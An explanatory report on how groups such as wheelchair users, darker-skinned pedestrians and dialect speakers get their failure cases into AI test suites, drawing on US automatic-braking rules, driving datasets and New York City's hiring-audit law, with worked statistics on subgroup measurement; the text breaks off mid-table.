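# How affected groups get their failure cases into AI tests

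## What an AI test suite is and how people go missing from it

An evaluation suite is the set of tests, data and scoring rules that people use to judge an AI system. Companies run suites on their own products before release, governments write them into law, and researchers publish them so that anyone can compare systems. Someone has to choose which people and situations a suite includes. If a car's software often fails to notice wheelchair users but the suite includes none, the car can still pass every test. Affected groups, and researchers working on their behalf, have tried several ways of getting such cases into the tests, with mixed success.

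### What a suite contains and what it decides

Researchers usually call a published test suite a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a critique of how AI labs use benchmark scores, adopts the field's common definition: one or more datasets plus a metric. The data include labels that give the right answer for each item, and the metric turns a system's answers into a score. No one can test a system on every input it might meet, so a benchmark uses a sample of examples that ought to be representative (*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

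Test suites for physical products also consist of test cases, each of which specifies a situation, its conditions, a measure and, if there is one, a pass mark. US law includes such a suite for automatic emergency braking (AEB), the car system that detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. In one test case from the online text of the rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a child-sized mannequin walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars in daylight as the test car approaches at a speed between 10 and 50 km/h. The car passes if it warns the driver and brakes without touching the mannequin. Engineers call the mannequin a test target, their term for a dummy that stands in for a person or a vehicle.

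The consequences of passing a test suite depend on who runs it. Under the US braking rule, carmakers will have to meet the standard to sell light vehicles built from September 2029, or from September 2031 if the government adopts the delay in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement from the road-safety regulator. Rating programmes turn results into stars for car buyers. Organisations also look at scores when choosing software, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations should inform. Scores can also determine whether a system is released. Branford and Kraft point to the EU's AI Act, whose accuracy requirements will help decide which high-risk systems may go on the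 market. In all these settings, fixing a failure that the suite omits does not improve a developer's result.

Four groups show the problem. The first three are vulnerable road users, meaning people on the road without a car body around them. Pedestrians with darker skin may be harder for camera-based detectors to pick out, particularly where the training pictures contain few of them. Wheelchair users have a different outline from people on foot. *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, by the US disability-rights organisation DREDF, mentions modelling and anecdotes in which automated vehicles sped up on meeting a wheelchair user, though neither gives a measured rate. Cyclists share the road with cars at speeds that a walking dummy does not reach. For the fourth group, speakers of minority dialects, the failure is in speech recognition. It is usually measured by word error rate, which is the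 number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Face recognition and face analysis are a useful comparison because outsiders have tested them for longer, most famously in the Gender Shades audit of 2018.

### Three ways of going missing

The simplest way for a group to go missing is for the data to contain hardly any of its members. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, had annotators label more than 90,000 people by hand in six widely used collections of street images. Wheelchair users and people on personal mobility devices made up less than 1%, and children about 1%. Dark-skinned people made up 11.84% of the people in BDD100K, a US dataset, and 18.01% in nuImages, from Boston and Singapore, and few appeared in the other four. The skin-tone figures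 are rough because annotators who labelled the same people agreed only moderately on skin tone, though they agreed well on means of transport, the category that covers wheelchairs. The US braking rule has a similar gap, since its physical pedestrian targets represent an adult and a child, walking or standing, but no cyclist or wheelchair user.

Photographing actors with mobility aids only partly fills such a gap. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents more than 28,000 labelled images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park. The people were graduate students acting the part, and none of them used a mobility aid in daily life. Images like these can test whether a detector recognises the shape of a wheelchair, but they are weaker evidence of how wheelchair users sit, move and equip their chairs.

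A group can also appear in a dataset's images without being labelled, and then nobody can compute a result for it. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how well eight pedestrian detectors worked across age, gender and skin tone, using four datasets. The only such labels already available were for skin tone, in BDD100K, so annotators added 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels by hand. The researchers did not assess skin tone in the European images because they showed so few dark-skinned people. On average, the detectors missed children more often than adults by 20.14 percentage points, a gap that could not have been measured with the original labels because none of the four datasets recorded age. The gap between darker- and lighter-skinned pedestrians was 0.44 points, and the gap between women and men was 1.19. These were research detectors from a few years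 ago, so the results are poor evidence about cars on sale now.

Evaluators normally compare groups using only the attributes that data collectors recorded, such as age and sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tests software that searches for badly served groups nobody has labelled. Labels can also be too coarse. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle*, note that existing mobility-aid datasets record the presence of a wheelchair but not its type, which matters when a vehicle has to carry one. They compiled 467 images that separate manual chairs from powered ones.

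Even a group that is present and labelled can disappear into an average. Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure for a whole benchmark, as NIST observes. Suppose a detector meets 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom use wheelchairs, with these results:

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 80 | 99.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% |

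The overall score is 99.0%. If an engineer fixes all the wheelchair misses, the score rises to 99.2%. It would rise by the same amount if the engineer fixed a quarter of the other 80 misses and none of the wheelchair ones.

This is because an overall score is an average that weights each group by its share of the data. The overall miss rate here is 0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 0.8%, or about 1%. A group that makes up half a percent of the data can't move the score by more than half a percentage point, even if the system misses every member. The miss rates in the example are invented, but the half-percent share fits the "less than 1%" that Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted.

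A stricter pass mark helps somewhat. The highest possible miss rate for a group is the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of the test. If wheelchair users are 0.5% of the pedestrians, a detector that scores 99.5% overall could be missing all of them, and one that scores 99.9% could be missing one in five. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew (2026) that many carmakers have learned the required score is closer to 99.997%. If that were the overall detection rate, the detector could miss at most 0.6% of wheelchair users. But a test with 10,000 pedestrians is much too small to establish such a rate, which allows only about one miss in every 33,000.

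The direct remedy is a subgroup result, a separate score for one group. A score based on only fifty people is imprecise. With 20 misses out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 28% to 54%. But even 28% is more than thirty times the miss rate for everyone else, so the result is still worth reporting. Samples shrink quickly when evaluators combine attributes, as with older women in wheelchairs. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes statistical modelling to ease this problem.

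The makers of a test suite can also leave a group out of the score altogether. The driving dataset nuScenes has labels for 23 classes of object, including wheelchairs. For the detection challenge, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), its makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Children were merged into the general pedestrian class, so their results are averaged with everyone else's. Wheelchairs were marked "void", so an entrant can miss every one of them without lowering its score. Liu and colleagues list nuScenes among the datasets that do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. That is true of the score, but the underlying labels do identify wheelchairs, so part of the work needed to produce a wheelchair result is already done.

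### Whose situation counts as rare

Someone chose the cutoff of 10,000 because some classes had only a handful of annotations. People commonly call what falls below such a cutoff an edge case, meaning a situation that the makers of a system or test regard as rare. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, written after about 30 years of work on self-driving cars, Koopman complains that public-relations departments use the term to deflect attention from embarrassing incidents.

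How rare a group seems depends on what one counts and where the data collectors drove. In the worked example, a wheelchair user is one pedestrian in 200, but every street crossing that person makes involves a wheelchair. At the same rates, a fleet of cars that encounters a million pedestrians would encounter 5,000 wheelchair users and miss 2,000 of them. In the counts by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, bicycle riders were about 20% of the people in KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe, about 7% in BDD100K, and very few in nuImages.

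Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. Yellow clothing is unusual in a fair-weather dataset, but road workers wear it every day.

The term "edge case" still reflects a real constraint. Koopman accepts that the number of edge cases is effectively infinite, so no test programme can include them all and someone must choose. Koopman proposes choosing by risk, which gives weight to severe events even when they are rare, and defining an edge case as anything the training data under-represent. By that definition, even a common situation can be an edge case if the collectors gathered too little data on it, and calling it one does not excuse a developer from filling the gap.

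### Routes and levels of uptake

A failure case is a situation where the system fails people in a particular group, whether or not any test suite contains it. People who want one tested have six main routes. An audit is a test of the system by people outside the company that made it, and it has influence mostly because the results are published. Rulemaking means persuading a government agency to write the case into a legal requirement. A rating programme can add the case to the score that buyers see, without banning anything. A standard is a technical document that a committee agrees on and companies or regulators may then adopt. In a lawsuit, people ask a court to order testing or reach a settlement that includes it. In a community-built test, members of the group write the cases or supply the recordings themselves.

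How far a failure case has got is its level of uptake:

1. Acknowledged: the people responsible for the system or the test accept that the failure exists.
2. Measured once: somebody has published a result for the group.
3. Measured routinely: the result appears with each new version or each round of testing.
4. Required to be passed: a product that fails the case fails the suite, with whatever that means for its sale, rating, purchase or release.
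5. Shown to have improved in products: repeated tests of what people actually use find that the failure has become less frequent.

A level applies to one case in one suite. The case of a child stepping out from behind parked cars in daylight will be at level 4 under the US braking rule once the rule takes effect, while the nuScenes challenge doesn't report a separate result for children. Cases also don't always move through the levels in order. A regulator can require a pass before most products can achieve one, and products can improve without a requirement.

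### When a route deserves the credit

A new test case that appears after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign produced it. Crediting the campaign, or any other route, requires dated tests from before and after the change, along with a statement of the cause in a document or from a decision-maker. That statement could be the explanation an agency publishes with a regulation, a committee's minutes, a court order, or a company's account of why it retrained a model. Such statements need some caution because companies tend to credit their own diligence. Without one, the route's effect is unproven, though it may still have had one.

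General technical progress is the most common rival explanation. Suppose next year's version of the detector misses 10 of the 50 wheelchair users and 40 of the other 9,950 pedestrians. Both miss rates have halved, and the rate for wheelchair users is still about fifty times higher, so a campaign isn't needed to explain the change. If only the wheelchair users' rate had fallen, general progress would be a poor explanation. Crash statistics are another possible explanation, because a regulator who sees cyclist deaths rising may add a cyclist test without having heard from any cyclists. Commercial interest can also be enough, since a speech-recognition company entering a new market has its own reasons to test the local dialect.

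Automatic braking shows how easily people could credit a rule with a change it mostly didn't cause. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a US research body that insurers fund, reports that 20 manufacturers have now fitted it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US. They did so under a voluntary commitment, almost three years before the US rule could first bind them. Someone who counted the cars with automatic braking in 2032 and credited the rule would be mostly wrong. Carmakers may have signed the commitment because buyers wanted the system or because they hoped to forestall regulation. Fitting the system is also easier than passing a test of it. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, NHTSA found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

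## Finding out who decides what is tested

NHTSA wrote the US braking rule, but it took the size and posture of its mannequins from a standard by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Someone who wants a wheelchair user in that test may therefore have to persuade two organisations. A group can find everyone involved by starting with the document that defines a pass, checking who can amend it, and then following its references to other documents.

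### Four owners of a car's tests

The regulator sets the legal minimum. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains both the rule and the agency's answers to more than a thousand public comments, so a reader can often find out why a particular case is missing. Some commenters asked for mannequins with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. NHTSA replied that these needed more development and said it would monitor them "as they are developed and standardized".

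That reply means the people who design and standardise test targets have to act next. ISO's committees draw their experts from national standards bodies, so an outsider normally joins through one of those bodies. A committee can't require carmakers to run a test, but a regulator may be unwilling to write one until the committee has finished its work.

Consumer rating programmes are the third owner. NHTSA runs the American one, the New Car Assessment Program, and Europe has its own, Euro NCAP. These programmes can take outside suggestions. NHTSA asked for comments on its ratings in March 2022 and was still using the comments in late 2024 to develop a crash-avoidance rating. The programmes also borrow from each other. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopted four Euro NCAP devices for measuring how badly the front of a car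 injures a pedestrian, along with most of Euro NCAP's scoring method.

A European precedent can help, but it doesn't guarantee that NHTSA will add a test. When NHTSA declined to add a mannequin of a small adult woman to the braking rule, it noted that it knew of no rating programme that used one. But it also left out cars turning into a pedestrian's path because it had too little research of its own, even though several commenters pointed out that Euro NCAP tests this.

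The manufacturer is the fourth owner. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA may test them afterwards. Besides the official cases, a carmaker's engineers can run recorded or simulated scenarios from a private library. They could add or remove a wheelchair user without asking anybody. Outsiders generally have no right to see the library or to get an answer to a proposal. Many cases that regulation doesn't cover are also left to the manufacturer. For example, the official mannequin always wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and NHTSA only encourages manufacturers to consider pedestrians in other colours of clothing.

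### Face recognition, speech, hiring and language models

Outside the car industry fewer tests are compulsory, and the company selling the system usually has more say.

| System | Who chooses the cases | How an outsider can propose one |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | NIST, for its public comparison of products; otherwise the developer or buyer | Write to NIST, or persuade a buyer to demand a test |
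| Speech recognition | Developers, and researchers who publish collections of recordings | Publish recordings with correct transcripts |
| Hiring tools in New York City | The City Council and the city's consumer and worker protection department | Speak at a hearing or comment on a draft rule |
| Language models | Developers, and the authors of the benchmarks they choose to run | Publish a benchmark, or add to a collection that accepts contributions |

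The easiest tests to change are often the ones that nobody has to use. Speakers of a dialect can publish their own recordings without a committee's approval, but speech-recognition companies don't have to test their products on them. NIST's face-recognition comparison is also voluntary, although buyers can look up the results. For language models, NIST has invited the public to comment on how to run benchmark evaluations, but each developer still decides which scores to publish in its model reports. Of the four rows in the table, only the New York hiring law requires anyone to compare groups.

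### What gets a case admitted

A US vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. These legal criteria explain most of NHTSA's decisions about individual test cases. Congress can also require the agency to act, as it did in 2021 when it ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking on new passenger vehicles. NHTSA added pedestrian tests under its general safety powers, so a test case can be included without a specific mandate.

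The need for a test is judged mostly by deaths. Turning cars account for about 48% of crashes between vehicles and pedestrians but only 5% of pedestrian deaths, and NHTSA gave this as one reason for leaving them out of its tests. A group whose members are often hurt but seldom killed is therefore less likely to get its failure cases tested.

A rule stated in objective terms needs a test that different laboratories can repeat. NHTSA wanted to include cyclists and motorcyclists eventually, but in preliminary tests it found problems with the design of the targets representing them and with how those targets affected the cars under test. It hadn't resolved these problems when it issued the rule.

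A test is practicable if carmakers can pass it in the time allowed and at a reasonable cost. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to drop the test with a pedestrian standing still in the dark. It argued that deaths in that situation were a small share of the total and that the test would force carmakers to install more sensors. According to NHTSA's account of the Alliance's figures, 479 people died this way on unlit roads from 2014 to 2021, which is about 60 a year, although the agency wrote "almost 50". NHTSA kept the test. All six 2023 models it had tried could pass in daylight and with upper-beam headlights at night, and half could pass with lower beams.

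Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule would cost $354 million a year, or between $550,000 and $680,000 for each equivalent life saved. That is far below the $11.6 million at which its parent department values a life when weighing a rule's costs against its benefits. An extra test case would still have to justify its own cost, and an average for the whole rule can't show whether it would.

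### What crash records leave out

NHTSA judged need from crash records. It counted 4,069 pedestrians who died in 2019 after the front of a light vehicle struck them, and broke the total down by speed limit, lighting and age. Of those deaths, 3,131 (77%) happened in the dark, which helps explain why NHTSA requires cars to avoid pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. About half happened where the speed limit was 40 mph (roughly 65 km/h) or lower, and the agency used that figure to defend testing at speeds up to 65 km/h.

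None of these tables includes race or mobility aids. The underlying database, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), has fields for both, but they are incomplete. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, worked out how incomplete the wheelchair field was.

They compiled two lists of wheelchair users who died as pedestrians from 2006 to 2012. FARS identified 185 and newspaper reports identified 107, with 37 people on both lists. FARS had therefore flagged only 37 of the 107 deaths in the newspapers, or 35%. If it flagged the same share of all such deaths, then the 185 were also about 35% of the true total. With a standard correction for small samples, the estimate is:

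(107 + 1) × (185 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528 deaths

The 95% confidence interval runs from 409 to 647. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If both lists drew on police reports, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

Most of the deaths that FARS had failed to flag were still in the database. Kraemer and Benton eventually found 252 of their 255 known cases there, but 67 of those were coded as pedestrians with no mention of a wheelchair. So even if NHTSA had added a wheelchair column to its tables, it could have been badly wrong. For 2006 to 2012, the column would have shown about 26 deaths a year, compared with an estimated 75 actual deaths.

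Those 75 deaths were about 1.5% of US pedestrian deaths at the time, so wheelchair users come near the bottom of any ranking by number of deaths. They rank much higher by risk per person. Kraemer and Benton estimated 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users a year, 36% higher than the rate of 1.52 per 100,000 in the whole population.

That headline figure doesn't adjust for age, and wheelchair users are older than the population as a whole. By a rough correction using the paper's age-specific rates, about 510 wheelchair users aged 30 and over would have died if they had died at the general rate for their age. That is close to the 528 deaths that the paper's estimates for those age groups add up to. Men still had more deaths than expected, 416 against about 290. Women who used wheelchairs had a lower rate than women in general, although the difference could be due to chance. The evidence of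 extra risk is therefore good for men and much weaker for wheelchair users as a whole. These rates also don't account for how often people are out on the road. If wheelchair users make fewer trips than other people, their risk per trip is higher than the rates suggest.

In 76% of the crashes where the record was clear, the driver had neither braked nor steered away, the situation automatic braking is meant for. Only 48% of the deaths happened in the dark, so a programme that focused on night-time tests because of the figures for all pedestrians would serve wheelchair users less well than other pedestrians.

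The number of deaths doesn't explain which cases got into the braking rule:

| Case | Approximate US deaths a year | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 to 9 | 31 | Yes |
| Pedestrian standing on an unlit road at night | 60 | Yes |
| Wheelchair user | 50 to 75 | No |
| Pedestrian in the path of a turning car | 200 | No |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The child figure is for 2019 and covers frontal impacts by light vehicles. The turning figure is NHTSA's 5% multiplied by the 4,069 deaths in 2019. For wheelchair users, the figure of 75 covers every kind of vehicle and impact, and the figure of 50 was calculated by assuming that the front of a light vehicle was involved as often as in other pedestrian deaths. The wheelchair figures are also old, and US pedestrian deaths rose from 4,302 in 2010 to an estimated 7,345 in 2022.

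Even so, it is fairly clear that NHTSA chose tests for which the technical work had already been done. For children and standing pedestrians, it had a standard mannequin and test results from real cars. It had no standard target for wheelchair users, and for turning cars it had the mannequins but not enough research. A group that can show a high death toll still needs somebody to develop the test target and do the research.

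Risk per person differs more sharply by race. According to *QuickStats* (2023), a bulletin of US death statistics, the age-adjusted pedestrian death rate in 2021 was 8.2 per 100,000 for American Indian or Alaska Native people, 4.4 for Black people and 1.9 for White people. This gap is a good reason to check that braking systems work for people with darker skin, but it isn't evidence that the systems fail, because the rates also reflect where people live, how much they walk and how dangerous their roads are.

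Counting injuries as well as deaths would help groups who are often hurt, but police records miss many injuries. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compares NHTSA's data with hospital data and suggests that NHTSA undercounts non-fatal injuries by about 16% for child pedestrians and 37% for child cyclists. A ranking based on those records would put cyclists too low.

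### The case for a short list

Testers have good reasons to add cases slowly. NHTSA doesn't allow repeat attempts in its compliance tests, so a single failed run can put a carmaker in legal trouble. A poorly designed dummy might cause a good car to fail. It might also allow a car to pass when its software recognises the dummy but misses real people. That would be worse for the group concerned than having no test, because people would assume the problem was solved.

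Waiting for better targets can also lead to deaths. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year, counting both pedestrians and people in cars. About 75 wheelchair users a year were dying in crashes of every kind, so delaying the entire rule for a year to finish a wheelchair target would probably have led to more deaths than the target could prevent in that year.

A test case is meant to protect more people than the one it depicts. NHTSA argues that a car able to stop for a mannequin running at 8 km/h should also stop for people who move more slowly. IIHS, the insurers' research body, told the agency there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male mannequin. If detection generalises in this way, a few demanding cases may protect more people than dozens of easy ones.

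The argument about delay is a convincing reason to begin with a short list but not to keep it short, because a regulator can issue the first rule and add cases later. NHTSA itself calls its pedestrian tests a "sound first step". The argument about generalisation depends on facts that someone has to check for each group. For example, a slow walker has much the same outline as a fast one, but a person in a wheelchair doesn't.

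There is still disagreement about who should do the checking. Commenters wanted assurance that braking systems detect people of all skin colours. NHTSA specified a range of skin colours for the mannequins, but said commenters had supplied no data showing that current systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones. That puts the burden of proof on people who usually have neither the cars nor a test track.

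### A law that names the groups

In New York City, lawmakers decided which groups a test must compare. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

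New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and for each race or ethnicity category that employers report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, then divides it by the rate for the most-selected category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The required comparisons don't include disability or age. *Null Compliance* avoids the term "bias audit" because the law covers so few groups and only one kind of bias.

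The federal categories were practical to use because many employers already collect those figures. But by using them, the city reproduced the gaps in an existing form, much as NHTSA's tables reproduce the gaps in crash records.

Before the bill became law, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the American Association of People with Disabilities and other organisations urged changes to it so that hiring tools would not deprive disabled people, or any other protected class, of economic opportunity (CDT, *Disability and civil rights groups coalition letter*, 2021). When the department consulted on its draft rules, CDT (2023) argued that the audit and notice requirements would not ensure accountability.

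Adding a "disabled" row to the audit would only partly fix the problem. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, so the numbers would be small and unreliable. Disabilities also differ so much that an average could hide the failure. For example, a video interview that works for a blind applicant may be useless to a deaf one. An auditor would learn more by trying the tool under specific conditions, such as with a screen reader or with an applicant who stammers.

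Even for the groups it covers, the law requires measurement but sets no pass mark. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under the department's guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, although they remain subject to other discrimination laws. For women or Black applicants, the audit requirement can achieve at most level 3 (routine measurement) on the scale of uptake.

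Whether it achieves even that depends on enforcement. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's criticisms included poor handling of complaints from the public and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

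## Measuring the failure

When commenters asked NHTSA to ensure that braking systems detect people of every skin colour, the agency replied that they had supplied no data showing a failure. Anyone who reports a near miss can expect a similar answer. Such a report is a good reason to run a test, but a carmaker can blame the light, or say that the car might have failed to detect a person of any skin colour, or that the software has changed since. A measurement has to address these objections in advance, or carmakers can easily dismiss it.

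### Defining the group and the error

Testers should decide who belongs to the group before they see any results, because a small change in the definition can widen or narrow the measured gap. Wheelchair users are fairly easy to identify in a street picture, although someone still has to decide whether a person on a mobility scooter counts. Disability in general is much harder to identify. Li and colleagues compared eight pedestrian detectors across age, gender and skin tone, but left out disability because annotators can't identify it consistently from a car's cameras. Street pictures can therefore provide evidence about people with visible equipment, but very little about others, such as deaf pedestrians.

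Skin tone is visible but hard to label. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. *TrustSkin* (2025), a paper about software that reads emotion from faces, calls the scale biased toward lighter skin and warns that lighting, camera sensors and annotators all affect the labels. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that even a single annotator labeled the same pedestrians differently on different occasions, probably because many of the pictures were tiny. They used only people whose image covered at least 10,000 pixels.

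Random errors in skin-tone labels make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 10% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 5% of lighter-skinned ones, the groups are the same size, and one skin-tone label in five is wrong. The measured rates will be 9% and 6%, so a gap of five points shrinks to three. Labelling errors that depend on the light can create a gap where none exists. If annotators tend to label people in shadow as darker-skinned, and the detector tends to miss people in shadow, the results will show a skin-tone gap even if skin tone makes no difference to detection. Recruiting volunteers and recording their skin tone under standard lighting avoids both problems, but gives a much smaller sample.

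The choice of which error to measure matters just as much. A pedestrian cares whether the car stops. Researchers who work from still pictures can't measure that, so they usually check whether the detector draws a box around the person. They compare that box with one drawn by hand, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If each box has an area of 100 units and the detector's is too far left by a fifth of its width, the boxes share 80 units out of a total of 120, or 67%. That counts as a detection if the pass mark is 50% but as a miss if it is 75%.

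Other kinds of AI system need other measures, such as word error rate for speech recognition and false positive rate for face recognition. Testers should choose the measure and its pass mark before they run the test. Otherwise critics can reasonably suspect them of picking whichever measure showed the biggest gap.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system misses 12 of 60 wheelchair users (20%) and 100 of 2,000 other pedestrians (5%). A carmaker might object that 60 people are too few to prove anything. The usual reply is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For small groups, a good choice is the score interval, where p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96:

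(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives miss rates of about 12% to 32% for wheelchair users and 4% to 6% for everyone else. The gap is 15 points, with an interval from about 7 to 27. If the true miss rate for wheelchair users were also 5%, a test of 60 people would produce 12 or more misses only about once in 28,000 attempts. So 60 people are plenty to show a gap, but its size remains uncertain.

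| Wheelchair users tested | Missed | 95% interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 (20%) | 7% to 45% |
| 60 | 12 (20%) | 12% to 32% |
| 240 | 48 (20%) | 15% to 26% |

Each row has four times as many people as the one above, and the interval gets roughly half as wide.

The same arithmetic applies when a company reports no failures. If a system misses nobody in n cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A system that detects all 60 wheelchair users in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of one in 20, which is the rate for other pedestrians in the example. If the test included only ten wheelchair users, the true miss rate could be more than a quarter.

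These calculations assume that the cases are independent, and pictures often aren't. If the 60 cases are 12 people photographed five times, a detector that misses someone once will probably miss them again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per person and r measures how similar the outcomes for one person are, from 0 to 1. With five pictures each and r at 0.5, the 60 cases count as 20 independent cases, and the interval widens to about 8% to 42%. A limited budget is usually better spent on more people than on more pictures of each.

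### Lighting, distance and matched pairs

A larger sample won't help if the wheelchair users were in harder conditions than everyone else. Suppose the crew filmed half the wheelchair users at night but only one in 20 of the other pedestrians:

| | Wheelchair users missed | Others missed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 of 30 (3%) | 63 of 1,900 (3%) |
| Night | 11 of 30 (37%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| All | 12 of 60 (20%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |

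The totals are the same as before, but the system treats the two groups alike by day and by night. The whole 15-point gap comes from the filming schedule. Lighting also has a large effect on braking in real cars. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and Perez-Rapela, 2024) found in track tests that switching to high beams made braking at night resemble braking by day.

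More often, lighting will explain part of a gap. Suppose the system had missed 3 of 30 wheelchair users by day and 9 of 30 at night, and 80 of 1,900 other pedestrians by day and 20 of 100 at night. If half the other pedestrians had been out at night, as half the wheelchair users were, their miss rate would have been about 12% instead of 5%. The gap would then have been about 8 points instead of 15. Uneven conditions can also hide a gap, for example if the crew films wheelchair users only at well-lit crossings.

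Distance works in much the same way, because a person twice as far away is half as tall in the picture. But some groups are smaller or more easily hidden at any distance. Someone in a wheelchair is lower than someone standing, so a parked car hides more of them. Li and colleagues found that children tended to have smaller boxes, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and obstruction affect eight detectors, compares groups at the same box height to check whether a gap remains. That comparison is useful to an engineer looking for the cause, but the full gap matters more to a child's parents, because their child's actual height affects whether the car detects them. A tester should report both the full gap and the gap at equal box height.

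Matched pairs deal with many of these explanations at once. The crew films a wheelchair user and then a person on foot at the same crossing, at the same distance, within a few minutes and in similar clothes. It varies who goes first, so that fading light doesn't always affect the same person. With 60 such pairs, the results might be:

| | Person on foot detected | Person on foot missed |
|---|---|---|
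| Wheelchair user detected | 47 | 1 |
| Wheelchair user missed | 10 | 2 |

The miss rates are still 20% and 5%. The system treated both people alike in 49 pairs, so the comparison depends on the other 11. If the wheelchair made no difference, either person in each of those 11 pairs would be equally likely to be the one missed, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time. This evidence is much weaker than the "once in 28,000" of the unmatched comparison, but a carmaker would find it harder to explain away because poor light or long distance would have affected both people in a pair.

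### The dispute over skin tone

Researchers did much of this work for pedestrian detection and skin tone, and the answer still changed. Wilson and colleagues labelled the skin tone of 487 pedestrians in the validation set of BDD100K, the US collection of street images. Developers keep this set aside for testing. Of the 487, 387 had lighter skin (types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale) and 100 had darker skin (types 4 to 6). They tested eight versions of two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms.

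| Overlap needed to count as a detection | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

The detectors found people in both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. A poor box could matter in a car that uses it to estimate where someone is standing, but it is a different failure from missing the person. Anyone who quotes the 11-point gap should say which failure they mean.

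Wilson and colleagues checked other explanations. When they removed people who were partly hidden, the gap on the strict measure was still 12.5 points, so obstruction wasn't the cause. In a separate check with a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap persisted in daylight and reversed at night, but the night pictures included only 15 darker-skinned people. When they tripled the weight of mistakes on darker-skinned pedestrians in training, scores on the strict measure rose for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for the larger, lighter-skinned group.

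The study's weak point is its small sample, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that the score for darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. Their formula is cautious and probably overstates the numbers needed. They also note that the pattern persisted in the larger training set. But the agreement among eight detectors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

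Li and colleagues' study seemed to settle the matter in August 2023. They counted misses at the 50% overlap, and the first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often by 7.52 percentage points. The average concealed a very odd pattern:

| Detector, first version | Lighter skin missed | Darker skin missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 30.7 |
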